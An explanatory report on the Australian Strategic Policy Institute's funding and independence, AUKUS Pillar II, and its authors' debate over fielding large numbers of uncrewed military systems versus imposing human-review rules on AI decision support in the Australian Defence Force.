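# The Australian Strategic Policy Institute on military AI, autonomous systems and AUKUS Pillar II

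## ASPI, The Strategist and the defence plans they discuss

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) is a think tank in Canberra that studies defence and national security. The Australian Government founded it in 2001 and still owns it. Its reports and its commentary site, The Strategist, contain an ongoing debate about how the Australian Defence Force (ADF), the country's navy, army and air force, should use artificial intelligence and uncrewed vehicles. Some authors want the ADF to field these vehicles in large numbers. Others want rules for AI-assisted decisions to be introduced with the software, or want AUKUS, Australia's technology pact with Britain and the United States, to deliver equipment that forces can use. All of them assume familiarity with government plans and terms that outsiders seldom know.

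ASPI is a company limited by guarantee, a legal form common among non-profits. The Minister for Defence appoints its governing Council, which includes a nominee of the Leader of the Opposition. ASPI had 66 staff in June 2025, most of them in Canberra, according to its *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025). Under its charter, ASPI is meant to give government an alternative source of advice, inform public debate and build expertise in strategic policy.

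Three ASPI programs are relevant to military AI. The Defence Strategy Program covers the ADF's operational needs, equipment and budget. The Cyber, Technology and Security Program runs the Critical Technology Tracker, a website that compares countries' research performance in 64 technologies, including AI and robotics. ASPI launched the Artificial Intelligence and Security Program in July 2026 under David Wroe, a senior fellow, with military adoption of AI among its subjects, as Cyber Daily reported in *ASPI launches AI and Security Program to tackle national security challenges* (2026). By October the institute was advertising for a senior analyst or head of the program, whose duties would include raising outside funding. The job ad describes a broad agenda that covers AI safety and alignment, competition between the United States and China, data centres and global standards.

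ASPI's publications differ considerably in standing. A special report is a detailed study of one issue, and ASPI says its research goes through internal and external peer review. A Defence Fellow's brief comes from outside the staff. ASPI describes the fellowship as a non-resident position for mid-career people, whose research is to align with the government's defence strategy. A Strategist article is commentary, and ASPI values the site for its speed. More than 300 authors wrote the site's 995 articles in 2024–25, so an article may come from an ASPI analyst or from someone with no other tie to the institute.

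ASPI does not take an institutional position in any of these formats. ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), a brief by the Defence Fellow Bryce Barros, carries a notice that the views are "those of the individual authors and do not necessarily reflect those of ASPI". In its opening statement to a Senate hearing in 2025, ASPI told senators that it has no institutional views at all. The case for large fleets of autonomous systems in Malcolm Davis's report is therefore his own, and his colleagues are free to disagree with it.

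### Funding and the dispute over independence

ASPI took in A$14.3 million in the year to June 2025.

| Source of revenue, 2024–25 | A$ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defence, core grant | 4.00 | 28.0% |
| Department of Defence, grant for the Washington office | 2.50 | 17.5% |
| Federal agencies, including other Defence contracts | 2.98 | 20.8% |
| Overseas governments | 1.44 | 10.0% |
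| Private sector outside defence | 1.11 | 7.8% |
| Civil society and universities | 0.67 | 4.7% |
| State, territory and local governments | 0.53 | 3.7% |
| Events | 0.49 | 3.4% |
| Defence companies | 0.40 | 2.8% |
| Interest and other | 0.20 | 1.4% |

The Department of Defence supplied about 52% of ASPI's revenue. That includes the two grants and another A$987,000, mostly for navy and air force courses and workshops, which is counted in the row for federal agencies. The US State Department provided more than half of the overseas money. Defence companies gave little by comparison. The largest contribution, A$150,000 from Thales Australia, went towards ASPI's annual defence conference, and DroneShield, which makes counter-drone equipment, paid A$30,000 as a corporate partner. The 2.8% figure slightly understates defence companies' share because ASPI lists Leidos, an American defence and technology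 contractor, under the ordinary private sector.

Critics suspect that an institute with funders like these will exaggerate threats, above all from China, and then recommend buying weapons. China makes this charge most loudly. Greene, in *Security think tank ASPI in search of new head after director leaves*, recalls that in 2020 China included ASPI's public funding in a list of fourteen grievances against Australia, and that a Chinese state media documentary called the institute the opposite of independent. China is not a neutral judge, since ASPI researches its treatment of the Uyghurs, but the documentary also drew on Geoff Raby, a former Australian ambassador to Beijing, who accused ASPI of fuelling a "so-called China threat".

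ASPI answers that it has many funders, that it publishes who they are, and that peer review protects the work. ASPI (2025) credits this spread of funders with keeping its research "free from undue influence". Because one department pays for half the budget, that is a weaker defence than disclosure, which lets readers check particular cases. For example, the SAPA group, which ASPI counts among its defence-industry funders, gave A$20,000 for the 2025 edition of the institute's yearly study of the defence budget, and ASPI's *The cost of Defence* (2025) thanks the company by name. Readers can therefore see that a company with an interest in defence spending helped to pay for the study, though the payment doesn't show that anyone distorted a finding.

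Funding has a clearer effect on which subjects get studied. ASPI suspended some of its research on China when the Trump administration paused State Department grants, according to Capital Brief's *ASPI suspends China research as Trump's cuts bite*. Public money has not made the institute deferential to ministers. Pat Conroy, the Defence Industry Minister, used ASPI's conference in June 2026 to complain of "errors and simplifications" in its work on the budget. This is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because an institute that criticises a government for spending too little on defence may annoy the minister and still please the department, the allies and the manufacturers.

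The government's own inquiry, *Independent Review of Commonwealth funding for strategic policy work* (Varghese, 2024), examined the whole think-tank sector and heard more comments, good and bad, about ASPI than about any other body. Peter Varghese, a former head of the foreign affairs department, praised several of ASPI's reports as ground-breaking. The main complaint he heard was about what he called "op-ed overreach" by ASPI's previous executive director, whose opinion pieces were said to rest on personal views instead of research and to be partisan at times. Varghese blamed ASPI's Council for allowing this. He also rejected cutting ASPI's funding because a government disliked its analysis. His general advice on outside funders was that boards should ask how a funder's business interests relate to a report's subject, and monitor how such funding, taken together, affects their appearance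 of independence.

Varghese recommended that think tanks compete for their operating funding every five years, that a government observer sit on the board of any that receives it, and that the government stop funding ASPI's Washington office. He also proposed a new Council of up to eight members, with three chosen by the minister, two by the Leader of the Opposition and up to three by the Council itself. The Australian Government (2024) agreed to end funding for the Washington office and accepted the observers and the new Council in principle. Justin Bassi, ASPI's executive director, objected that the changes would tighten government control of think tanks. In *Foreign policy think tank ASPI in the firing line after Varghese review*, a news story on Senator Paterson's website, Bassi called officials on think-tank boards "a clear interference in their internal decision-making".

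The competition opened in September 2026 with A$59 million over five years, as the Department of Defence announced in *Defence Strategic Policy Research Program grants now open* (2026). Under the *Defence Strategic Policy Research Program*, grants will run from 2027–28 to 2031–32, and the Minister for Defence will choose the winners on a committee's advice. ASPI's core funding therefore depends on a decision by the minister whose plans its authors assess. ASPI's leadership is also changing, since Bassi will not seek a second term when his current one ends in 2027.

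### AUKUS and its two pillars

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS in September 2021. *AUKUS Pillar 2*, Broinowski's briefing for the Australian Parliament, describes AUKUS as a security partnership that lets its members develop and transfer advanced military technology. It is not a formal alliance. Pillar I is to give Australia eight nuclear-powered, conventionally armed submarines by the 2040s. Pillar II covers everything else the three countries want to develop together, and it grew out of an older technical cooperation programme that also includes Canada and New Zealand.

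The partners chose six areas of technology for Pillar II:

- undersea warfare, which includes uncrewed craft and the sensors that find submarines
- quantum technologies, such as sensors that could help a vessel navigate without satellites
- artificial intelligence and autonomy
- advanced cyber, meaning the attack and defence of computer networks
- hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, and defences against them
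- electronic warfare, the jamming and deceiving of radars and radios.

Two further working groups support the other six. One, on innovation, deals with how ideas from companies reach the three militaries, and the other, on information sharing, deals with how the three countries share secrets. Problems in either area can stall a shared project even when the technology works. Other countries may join individual projects. The partners named Japan as a candidate in April 2024, and Australia and South Korea discussed a Korean role the following month.

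Pillar II has no single product comparable to the submarines, which makes its progress hard to judge. The Department of Defence defines Pillar II's mission as speeding up the development and delivery of advanced capabilities, with an emphasis on near-term military needs. Yet the partners did not name their first "signature project" until 30 May 2026, more than four and a half years after the pact began. The project covers payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles.

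### The strategy of denial and the money behind it

Australia's defence policy rests on a strategy of denial. The aim is to make it too hard for an adversary to project force against the country through its northern approaches, the seas, islands and airspace between Australia and Asia. Denial is meant to deter an adversary by convincing it that an attack would fail. Strategists distinguish this from deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation after an attack. Denial makes it especially important to find and stop forces far from the coast, over distances that a small military struggles to cover. In *Australian international defence cooperation and competition*, a parliamentary committee interpreted the priority given to denial as a sign that Australia's strategic focus remains its own region.

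The government sets out this policy in the National Defence Strategy (NDS), which it issues every two years. The first appeared in 2024, and the Department of Defence (2025) tied the second to the 2026–27 budget. Each NDS comes with an Integrated Investment Program (IIP), a ten-year plan for spending on equipment and the bases, software and support that go with it. Under the 2026 IIP, the government plans to invest about A$425 billion by 2035–36.

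That is a ten-year plan, whereas the yearly defence budget also covers wages and running costs. ASPI's *The cost of Defence* (2026) puts total defence spending for 2026–27 at about A$181.9 million a day, or A$66 billion over the year. Defence Connect, in *Cash?*, reported that the same study found funding shortfalls and spending weighted towards the later years of the plan. This timing matters to the case for uncrewed systems that could arrive soon, because money planned in the IIP for the 2030s can't pay for them earlier.

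Even after building a prototype that works, a company can wait years for a military to write a requirement, find the money and sign a contract, and a small firm may not last that long. Defence (the ADF together with its department) created the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator in 2023 to shorten the wait. The Accelerator pays companies and researchers to develop solutions to problems the ADF wants solved, and is meant to move successful prototypes into service.

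### Autonomy and human control

An uncrewed system is a vehicle with no one aboard, whether or not it is autonomous. An autonomous system selects and carries out actions within set limits without continuous human direction.

If a sailor ashore steers a small armed boat by radio as it patrols a strait with no crew, the boat is uncrewed but not autonomous. An autonomous version might plan its own route, avoid collisions and pick out a suspicious vessel with its cameras. If it sends a picture ashore and cannot fire until an officer approves that particular shot, a human is "in the loop". If it will fire after thirty seconds unless the officer stops it, the human is "on the loop", supervising without approving each action. If no one can step in once the boat has left harbour, the human is "out of the loop", and people control the boat only through the limits they set beforehand on where it may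 go, what it may attack and for how long.

The same boat can operate at several of these levels at once. It may steer itself but need permission to shoot, so calling it an "autonomous weapon" doesn't make clear who decides what. The label "on the loop" can also overstate a person's control. An officer who watches forty boats and has thirty seconds for each decision is on the loop, but may not be able to judge any of the targets.

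AI decision support raises a related problem, even without a robot. In this case, software sorts the reports from all forty boats and recommends which vessel to intercept first, and a human commander gives the order. The commander formally makes the decision, but in practice the choice depends on what the software put at the top of the list. Defence's AI policy has to deal with that kind of influence as well as with machines that act by themselves.

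Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a commander cannot supervise a deeply submerged vehicle like a boat on the surface. An uncrewed undersea vehicle on a long patrol must either come up to receive instructions, which may give away its position, or act within limits set before it dived.

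## The case for fielding autonomous systems in large numbers

Denial requires a force that can keep watching and defending the northern approaches even after losing some of its ships and aircraft. Malcolm Davis (2025), a senior analyst in ASPI's Defence Strategy Program, argues in *Aligning for advantage* that the ADF is too small to do this. His special report came out in December 2025, four months before the government's new defence plans.

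Davis rates the ADF as world class in skill and experience but says it lacks numbers, or "mass". It has a few complex and expensive ships, submarines and jets, too few to last through a long war against a major power. Buying more would cost too much and need crews that a small workforce can't supply. He argues that the ADF should get its extra mass from uncrewed vehicles, because they cost less, arrive sooner and put fewer people in danger. He takes the phrase "precise mass" from Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, who argues that cheap satellites and commercial technology now let armed forces have many accurate weapons, instead of having to choose between many crude ones and a few accurate ones.

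The argument about people is weaker than the argument about money, because people still have to launch, repair and supervise uncrewed vehicles. In a trial phase that ended in July 2025, one operator aboard an air force radar plane controlled two uncrewed aircraft, a modest ratio for a large fleet. Davis doesn't estimate how many people his larger force would need.

He makes six recommendations:

1. Buy a high–low mix of autonomous systems for all three services, and design, test and deploy them quickly.
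2. Replace the services' separate and ageing documents on autonomous systems with one joint concept, refreshed every two years.
3. Build an "ecosystem" of military units, companies and researchers that keeps upgrading systems after they enter service.
4. Work with allies through AUKUS Pillar II, and narrow Pillar II to autonomy, strike, and air and missile defence.
5. Invest more in counter-drone systems, especially electronic warfare, lasers and microwave weapons.
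6. Be ambitious about how the ADF uses autonomous systems, for example by building a "drone wall" to the north.

### The high–low mix

A high–low mix pairs a few costly, highly capable systems with many cheap ones. Davis puts two Australian-built vehicles at the high end. The MQ-28A Ghost Bat, from Boeing Defence Australia, is an uncrewed combat aircraft that flies alongside crewed fighters. An air force commander quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force* described it as "semi-autonomous" after more than 100 flights. Ghost Shark, from Anduril Australia, is an extra-large uncrewed undersea vehicle for long-range surveillance and strike.

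Davis supports both, but he worries that Defence will stop there and repeat its habit of buying a few superb machines, this time uncrewed. The low end of the force would consist of vehicles that a commander can accept losing. They would spread sensors and weapons over a wider area and let the force keep fighting after losses. *Lessons for the ADF from Operation Spider's Web*, published by the air force's research centre, the Air and Space Power Centre, similarly recommends a high–low mix because not every target needs an expensive missile.

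Davis does not say what price counts as cheap, and recent purchases vary widely. In August 2025 the Australian Department of Defence (2025) announced the purchase of a little over A$1.5 million worth of small Australian-made drones. The Strategist's *Faster, please* describes a larger order of 110 drones from two manufacturers for more than A$100 million, or about A$0.9 million each if the money covers only the aircraft. The government is also paying A$176 million for 40 of the navy's Bluebottles, uncrewed surface vessels that run on sun, wind and waves, or A$4.4 million each. All of these are low-end systems compared with a Ghost Shark, but a budget that buys thousands of the smallest drones would buy only a few dozen Bluebottles.

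### One concept and a continuous loop

A military concept describes how a force expects to fight, so that planners can work out what it needs. The ADF's joint concept for robotic and autonomous systems dates from 2020. The navy has a strategy from the same year and a campaign plan from 2022, the army updated its strategy in 2022, and the air force has no equivalent. Davis wants a single document to replace these, written with industry and government scientists and revised in step with the NDS and IIP. A lesson from a current war could then change what all three services buy at the next two-yearly budget decision.

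Two years is still slow for this technology, so Davis also proposes a continuous loop. Engineers design a vehicle, a factory builds a first batch, and units use it in operations or exercises and report what failed. The engineers then change the design for the next batch. This requires a modular vehicle, so that technicians can swap a sensor or install new software without redesigning the whole machine. Davis envisages hardware changes in days or weeks and software changes in hours. He also wants the ADF to replace models regularly instead of paying to maintain them for decades.

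Davis's example is Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative that brings soldiers, officials and private developers together. Developers can use it to get money and expert help and to test their products in combat. Military units choose drones and jammers from an online marketplace, which Davis compares to Amazon, so the people who will use the equipment decide what sells. A product can go through research and development in a few months or even weeks. Davis thinks Australia's nearest counterpart, the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator, is too cautious because it favours fairly mature technology and pays for small numbers of prototypes that then go through ordinary procurement. He also thinks caution about law and ethics slows things further.

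The Accelerator's record with small drones supports his argument. According to Erik Davis (2025), in *The ADF isn't nearly fast enough*, it set industry the challenge in July 2023 and did not list strike among the uses. Three companies demonstrated their drones in April 2024, and the A$1.5 million purchase followed in August 2025, so a tiny order of simple machines took about two years. Ghost Shark, a far more complex vehicle, went from the start of development in 2022 to a production contract in September 2025. Complexity therefore can't be the main cause of delay. Ghost Shark had a committed customer that shared the development cost, while the small-drone makers had the prospect of a small sale.

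Brave1 also depends on Ukraine being at war. Ukrainian units test equipment against Russian jamming every day, and their losses keep new orders coming to factories. The ADF could give its units a budget and a marketplace, but they would have to test equipment in exercises and would lose too few drones to need many replacements. Davis calls for a larger defence industry but does not estimate the peacetime orders that would keep it in business. He also asks whether Australia might create a joint organisation like Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Force, a separate service that handles drone operations, training and doctrine, but he does not answer the question.

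### The drone wall

Davis offers the drone wall as one example of what the ADF could do with such a fleet. He had floated it a month earlier in The Strategist's *How Australia could build a northern wall of drones*, as a way to detect and intercept incoming aircraft, missiles and swarms of drones. The wall has no physical barrier. It is a defence in depth across the air and sea approaches, and from the outside in it consists of:

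- Ghost Bats, far forward, which find and attack enemy aircraft, missiles and drones
- a larger number of cheaper uncrewed aircraft behind them, carrying sensors and missiles
- crewed F-35A and F/A-18F fighters
- ground-based air defences around the most important northern bases and facilities.

Bluebottles and other uncrewed boats would support the aircraft from the sea surface, while Ghost Sharks and the smaller Speartooth vehicles would operate underwater. Commercial satellites in low orbit would connect them all in a mesh network, in which each vehicle can pass on what the others detect. Davis adds that the ADF could switch the same force quickly from defence to attack.

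Davis does not say how many vehicles the wall would need, where they would be based or what they would cost. The second layer supplies the mass but is the least developed. It is the only layer of aircraft that he describes without naming a type. The wall is also in some tension with his advice on counter-drone weapons, because both uncrewed layers would fight largely with missiles, and he calls expensive missiles an inefficient answer to swarms of cheap drones.

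### What it costs to stop a drone

Davis bases that judgement on a comparison by Andreas Schwer, chief executive of EOS Australia. Schwer does not specify a currency. The last column of the table below compares his prices with that of a $50,000 attack drone.

| Weapon | Cost of one shot | Shots for the price of a $50,000 drone |
|---|---|---|
| Missile | $500,000 to $1 million | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| Rocket | $15,000 to $25,000 | 2 to 3 |
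| Cannon round | about $150 | about 330 |
| Laser | $1 | 50,000 |

The case against using expensive missiles to stop cheap drones is sound. The Strategist's *To beat cheap drones, Australia must make cheap interceptors* reports that US forces fired PAC-3 interceptors, at US$3.7 million each, at Iranian Shahed drones worth US$50,000 at most. On 24 March 2026 Russia launched nearly 900 drones of this kind at Ukraine. Firing one PAC-3 at each would have cost about US$3.3 billion, to stop drones worth about US$45 million at most. A single shot may still be worthwhile if it saves a radar station, but no country could afford to meet attacks of that size this way every day.

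The case for lasers is much less certain. Schwer's company sells counter-drone lasers, and cannons too, so he has an interest in the answer. His figures also leave out the price of the weapon and the number of shots it takes to hit something. If a cannon needs 100 rounds for each drone, the cost per kill is $15,000, about the same as a rocket. If a laser costs $10 million and destroys 100 drones in its lifetime, each kill costs about $100,000, twice the price of the drone. If it destroys 10,000, the cost falls to about $1,000. Lasers therefore pay off where attacks are frequent, but a base near Darwin might not be attacked for years. Each site would also need its own lasers, because a laser needs a clear line of sight and cloud or dust weakens the beam. Lasers could still be useful, since their supply of shots is limited mainly by electricity, but the "$1" figure covers little more than the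 power for a shot.

### Range, price and the lessons of Ukraine

Davis had already identified the hardest problem with his own argument. In *If AUKUS Pillar Two isn't focused*, published in The Strategist in August 2025, he wrote that Australia needs systems with long range, high endurance and high performance because of its vast maritime surroundings, and that these would probably be quite different from those Ukraine uses. If their price rises too far, he warned, Australia will end up "re-creating the existing force structure but with uncrewed systems". The December report acknowledges that Australia's circumstances are distinctive but does not resolve this problem.

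Longer range makes a vehicle more expensive. It needs more fuel or a bigger battery, and therefore a larger body and a stronger engine. To operate beyond the horizon, it also needs a satellite link or enough autonomy to manage without one. Commanders are less willing to lose a more expensive vehicle. The small drones that the army tried out in 2025, which were piloted by video, had a range of 20 kilometres. Launched from the coast, they could reach a hostile ship only at the very end of its voyage.

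Some designs avoid part of the trade-off. A Bluebottle is slow, but it can stay at sea for long periods because it harvests its energy. A Shahed flies a long way for US$50,000 because it doesn't have to return. Open Forum's *Learning from Ukraine* describes how Russia and Ukraine have both moved from small quadcopters towards fixed-wing drones with more range and endurance. Russia builds one of these, the Molniya, out of plywood and foam, and it can carry smaller drones towards the front. Long range is therefore affordable for a drone on a one-way trip to a fixed location. A warship moves, so a drone sent after it needs costly sensors to find it again on arrival or costly radio links to receive updates on the way.

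Ukraine's experience therefore applies to some Australian tasks better than others. It applies well to guarding northern bases and to soldiers fighting ashore, where distances are short and small drones are useful. Ukraine's expansion of drone production is also relevant. Seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, and Ukraine later announced an annual target of around four million. But most of those are small machines for a land front, so their number is little guide to how many long-range vehicles Australian factories could produce. Ukraine has also sunk Russian warships with uncrewed boats, but in the Black Sea, where the targets were never more than several hundred kilometres from a friendly shore.

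### What the government has funded

The Australian Department of Defence's *2024 Integrated Investment Program* (2024) has three budget lines for autonomous systems, which total A$10.2–13.4 billion over ten years. Davis correctly writes that the government had approved only A$640 million, but gives the planned total as A$16.4–21.4 billion. This is probably because of a misplaced decimal point, since reading the army's A$690–890 million as A$6.9–8.9 billion produces exactly Davis's total.

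The slip changes the story. The Australian Department of Defence's *2026 Integrated Investment Program* (2026) came with an official figure of A$12–15 billion for autonomous and uncrewed systems, which looks like a cut of more than a quarter beside Davis's total. Beside the correct total it is a rise. The same three lines appear in both plans:

| Budget line, ten-year total | 2024 plan | Approved in 2024 | 2026 plan | Approved in 2026 |
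|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undersea warfare and uncrewed maritime systems | A$5.2–7.2bn | A$170m | A$4.8–5.8bn | A$1.8bn |
| Army uncrewed tactical systems | A$690–890m | A$190m | A$1.5–2bn | A$42m |
| Air force uncrewed air systems | A$4.3–5.3bn | A$280m | A$6.1–8.1bn | A$1.1bn |
| Sum | A$10.2–13.4bn | A$640m | A$12.4–15.9bn | A$2.9bn |

The comparison is approximate because the two plans cover different decades and the maritime line includes some undersea equipment other than vehicles. The official figure of A$12–15 billion covers a different set of items again. The Australian Department of Defence divides it into up to A$8.1 billion for air, A$4.5 billion for sea and A$2.4 billion for land, all of it already counted under other headings in the plan.

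Approved funding for uncrewed systems has more than quadrupled, and nearly all of the increase is for high-end systems. The increase follows the A$1.7 billion contract for Ghost Sharks and a A$1.4 billion commitment to make the Ghost Bat operational. Approved funding for the army's uncrewed systems fell, but the figures count only unspent money, so deliveries may explain part of the drop. Open Forum's *Send in the drones* reports that smaller systems of all kinds are to receive A$2.2–3.1 billion over the decade. That is about a fifth of the uncrewed total and well under 1% of the A$425 billion program. So far the budget is weighted towards a few advanced machines, as Davis feared.

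The plan's language is closer to Davis's. The Australian Department of Defence now says that "cheaper, attritable systems", meaning ones a force can accept losing, give an advantage over larger and more expensive equipment. It promises large numbers of low-cost robots on land, at sea and in the air, and the 40 new Bluebottles will bring the Bluebottle fleet to 55. Four months is too short for Davis's report to have shaped a ten-year budget, so the overlap suggests that he and the planners were drawing the same lessons from Ukraine.

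The government has followed his advice on counter-drone systems most closely. It has committed up to A$7 billion to them, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Australia to invest up to $7 billion in counter-drone defence*, and the first new systems reached all three services by April 2026. Lasers and similar weapons remain a longer-term investment. But The Strategist's *Get on with it, Defence. Counter-drone capability is urgent* found only one base, RAAF Darwin, with a publicly known defence against small drones, and the main army-led project will not deliver its full capability until 2032.

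The response on faster procurement is partial. The Accelerator's ten-year budget rises from up to A$3.8 billion to up to A$4.3 billion, and its main projects now normally have three years to deliver, but the Australian Department of Defence proposes nothing like a marketplace where units choose their own equipment. It also keeps all six technology areas of AUKUS Pillar II. The plan's chapters on uncrewed systems don't mention a drone wall or a new joint concept. The lack of a joint concept is the more serious gap, because without one the government has not said how many uncrewed vehicles a strategy of denial requires, and no one can tell whether A$15 billion would buy enough.

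## The case for limits on AI-assisted decisions

The ADF's uncrewed vehicles will send back more data than people can read, so Defence is also buying software to sort it and recommend what to do. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces* (2026), Aina Turillazzi argues that Defence is adding this software faster than it is writing rules for its use. Turillazzi is a doctoral researcher at the Australian National University, and wrote the brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a group in Seoul that works mainly on nuclear risks. Two months later, she condensed the argument in *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026), published in The Strategist.

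Turillazzi wants the ADF to adopt AI. She expects it to prevent some mistakes, for example by tracking ships more accurately in crowded waters. It could also make supplies more reliable, so that commanders feel less pressure to act before an enemy cuts them off. But she thinks that in a crisis the same software could help start a war that no one intended.

### Compressed decision time

Defence is paying for two air force projects that shorten the time between detecting something and responding to it. The Joint Air Battle Management System, at A$2–3.2 billion, uses machine learning to help coordinate air and missile defence when an enemy is jamming radars and radios. Distributed Ground Station Australia, at A$1.3–2 billion, processes the intelligence that aircraft collect.

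Defence wants faster decisions. Its chief data integration officer, Paul Robards, told Defence Connect that the advantage will go to forces that move from sensing to acting "much more rapidly and confidently". The Strategist's *AI in theatre* (2025), part of a series that Microsoft supported, also argues for cutting decision cycles from hours to seconds. The case for speed is hard to dispute in a battle, but Turillazzi argues that in a crisis, leaders may have to decide whether to raise their forces' readiness before they know what the other side is doing, and that each military step leaves diplomats less time.

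She proposes a threshold at which the software must pause for human review before anyone acts on its recommendation. The brief also proposes a "slow mode" for crises, in which the software requires stronger evidence and displays its uncertainty.

Suppose a seabed sensor north of Australia picks up a faint noise during a crisis over Taiwan. Software matches it to a Chinese submarine with 85% confidence and recommends that the navy raise its readiness and send an armed aircraft. With no threshold to hold it back, the alert reaches Australian and American headquarters within a minute. The duty officer sees the 85% figure and approves the recommendation. American commanders see both the alert and the Australian response, take them for two separate signs of danger, and raise their own readiness. Chinese commanders notice and do the same. An hour later an analyst finds that the noise came from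 a fishing boat, but by then three navies are on alert and none wants to stand down first.

With a threshold, the duty officer can't approve a change in readiness on the software's recommendation alone. The system searches for a second source, shows that the 85% rests on one short recording, and refers the decision to a senior officer. Meanwhile the navy keeps tracking the contact and sends an unarmed drone, which photographs the fishing boat twenty minutes later.

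If the contact is real, waiting gives it time to move. A submarine travelling at 10 knots would cover about 6 kilometres in those twenty minutes, which the navy could probably tolerate. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour would cover 300, so the same delay would make air defence useless. Thresholds therefore have to vary with the decision, and an adversary who learned them could time an attack to exploit them. Turillazzi doesn't list the decisions that should wait or specify who would switch on slow mode.

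Her precedents don't fill the gap. The US Department of Defense requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons that select and engage targets, once before development and again before fielding, but it doesn't require a pause during a live decision. NATO's principles require clear human responsibility but don't specify when software must wait. An essay on command responsibility on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website, offers a more detailed model. Under its "second pair of eyes" rule, a second officer would have to approve any AI-recommended strike expected to cause civilian harm above a set level. Each unit would write down that level, the second officer's rank and the longest delay it would accept.

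### Automation bias

People who have to approve a machine's recommendations under pressure tend to trust them too much, which psychologists call automation bias. The software gives a confident score with little explanation, and the officer has no time to investigate. Turillazzi says the officer's job then changes from assessing evidence to confirming a recommendation. Her counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 had the time and confidence to doubt a satellite warning of American missiles and judged it a false alarm.

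Military writers share the concern. David Guthrie warns that the ADF could become an organisation of "validators rather than thinkers". Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, who edited an *Australian Army Journal* special issue on military AI, ask whether operators surrounded by sensors and data can remain more than "morally inert actioning devices". The best-known case is Lavender, an Israeli system that helped to identify people as targets in Gaza. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that staff approved its recommendations after about twenty seconds. The Israeli military rejects that reporting and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The essay on The Cove concludes that a military can't show outsiders that its officers really review such recommendations unless it can document how they do so, and this holds whichever account is correct.

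Turillazzi's remedy is an auditable record of high-stakes decisions, including which version of the model produced the advice and the assumptions behind it. An audit can reveal a pattern across decisions, though it comes too late to correct any of them. If officers have approved thousands of recommendations and rejected none, either the software is very reliable or the officers are not properly checking its advice. Testers could find out which by inserting false contacts during exercises and counting how many the officers catch. Turillazzi also asks for regular adversarial testing and for Defence to keep enough technical staff to understand the records.

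Turillazzi also argues that removing people from decisions conflicts with a requirement for informed human judgement in targeting, which she mistakenly attributes to Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross factsheet *Legal Review of New weapons* explains that Article 36 obliges states to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful before giving them to their forces. The rules on precautions in attack are in Article 57, which requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not.

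The correction helps her case, because an officer who confirms a recommendation without examining it may well have failed to do everything feasible. The correction also separates two duties. Lawyers carry out an Article 36 review while a state is developing or buying a weapon, so the review can delay a purchase, whereas Article 57 applies to every attack. The distinction is slightly less clear for software, because an update can change a system that lawyers have already approved. The essay on The Cove therefore suggests that Defence define which changes to a decision-support model should lead to a new review.

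### Undersea surveillance and nuclear submarines

Turillazzi's third problem concerns a rival's belief that it could lose its missile submarines. Nuclear powers put missiles on submarines because submarines are hard to find. If an enemy destroyed every missile on land, those at sea could still strike back, and this "second-strike" force is meant to deter the first attack. A country that thinks it is about to lose that force has a reason to act early.

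Australia is spending A$5.6–8.3 billion on the Integrated Undersea Surveillance System, a network of fixed and mobile sensors, and Ghost Sharks will also collect information underwater. The purpose is conventional defence, but Turillazzi writes in The Strategist that a Chinese naval commander who observed this activity in a crisis could not easily tell whether Australia and its allies were guarding their approaches or hunting China's missile submarines. A commander who feared the latter might escalate to regain freedom of movement.

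She proposes that Australia state publicly which decisions it will never hand to AI. The United States and China have already affirmed that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Her proposal is the least convincing of her remedies because it doesn't address the fear she describes. A submarine captain wants to know whether anyone is following, and would get little comfort from learning that a human must approve any torpedo launch. A promise not to track missile submarines would address that fear more directly, but China couldn't verify it, and the ADF may have to track a submarine for some time before it knows what kind it is. A public statement could still reduce the separate fear that an Australian machine might attack on its own.

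Gerald Mako makes more practical proposals in *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. He wants the AUKUS partners to agree on a threshold for when undersea systems may operate without direct supervision. For a deeply submerged vehicle, the limits set before it dives would have to serve as that threshold. He also wants the partners to set up rapid communication channels for use after an incident, and he calls for regional talks on notification and incident reporting.

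### What Defence's AI policy already requires

Well before Turillazzi's call for rules, The Strategist's *I, Killer Robot* (February 2024) argued that Australia needed an AI policy written for defence, instead of ethical principles meant for civilian AI. It also reported that Australia's diplomatic position was to oppose a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but to accept their use only with meaningful human intervention and never against civilian populations.

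The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in March 2026, covers AI in everything from office software to weapons, at every stage from research to disposal. Each AI system must have an Accountable Officer, a named official who answers for what it does, and Defence must document each transfer of that role. Staff must seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity on whether AI in a weapon needs an Article 36 review. Controls must be proportionate to the harm a system could cause.

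Turillazzi's June article doesn't mention this policy, which already covers part of what she asks for.

| Proposed remedy | What the policy requires | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds that force human review | The Accountable Officer ensures that people supervise each system in a suitable way | Points at which software must wait, and rules for a crisis |
| Auditable records of high-stakes decisions | Traceable inputs and outputs, after-action evaluation, and reviews after incidents | A duty to record each high-stakes decision made with AI |
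| Public statement of what AI will not decide | Humans remain accountable for all uses and outcomes | A list of decisions reserved for humans |

The policy comes closest to meeting the remedies on record-keeping. Its promise of accountability does less to meet the third remedy than it seems to, because an official can be accountable for a machine that acts alone. The Australian Department of Defence lists "Machine-Machine-Teaming" among the possible ways to control a system.

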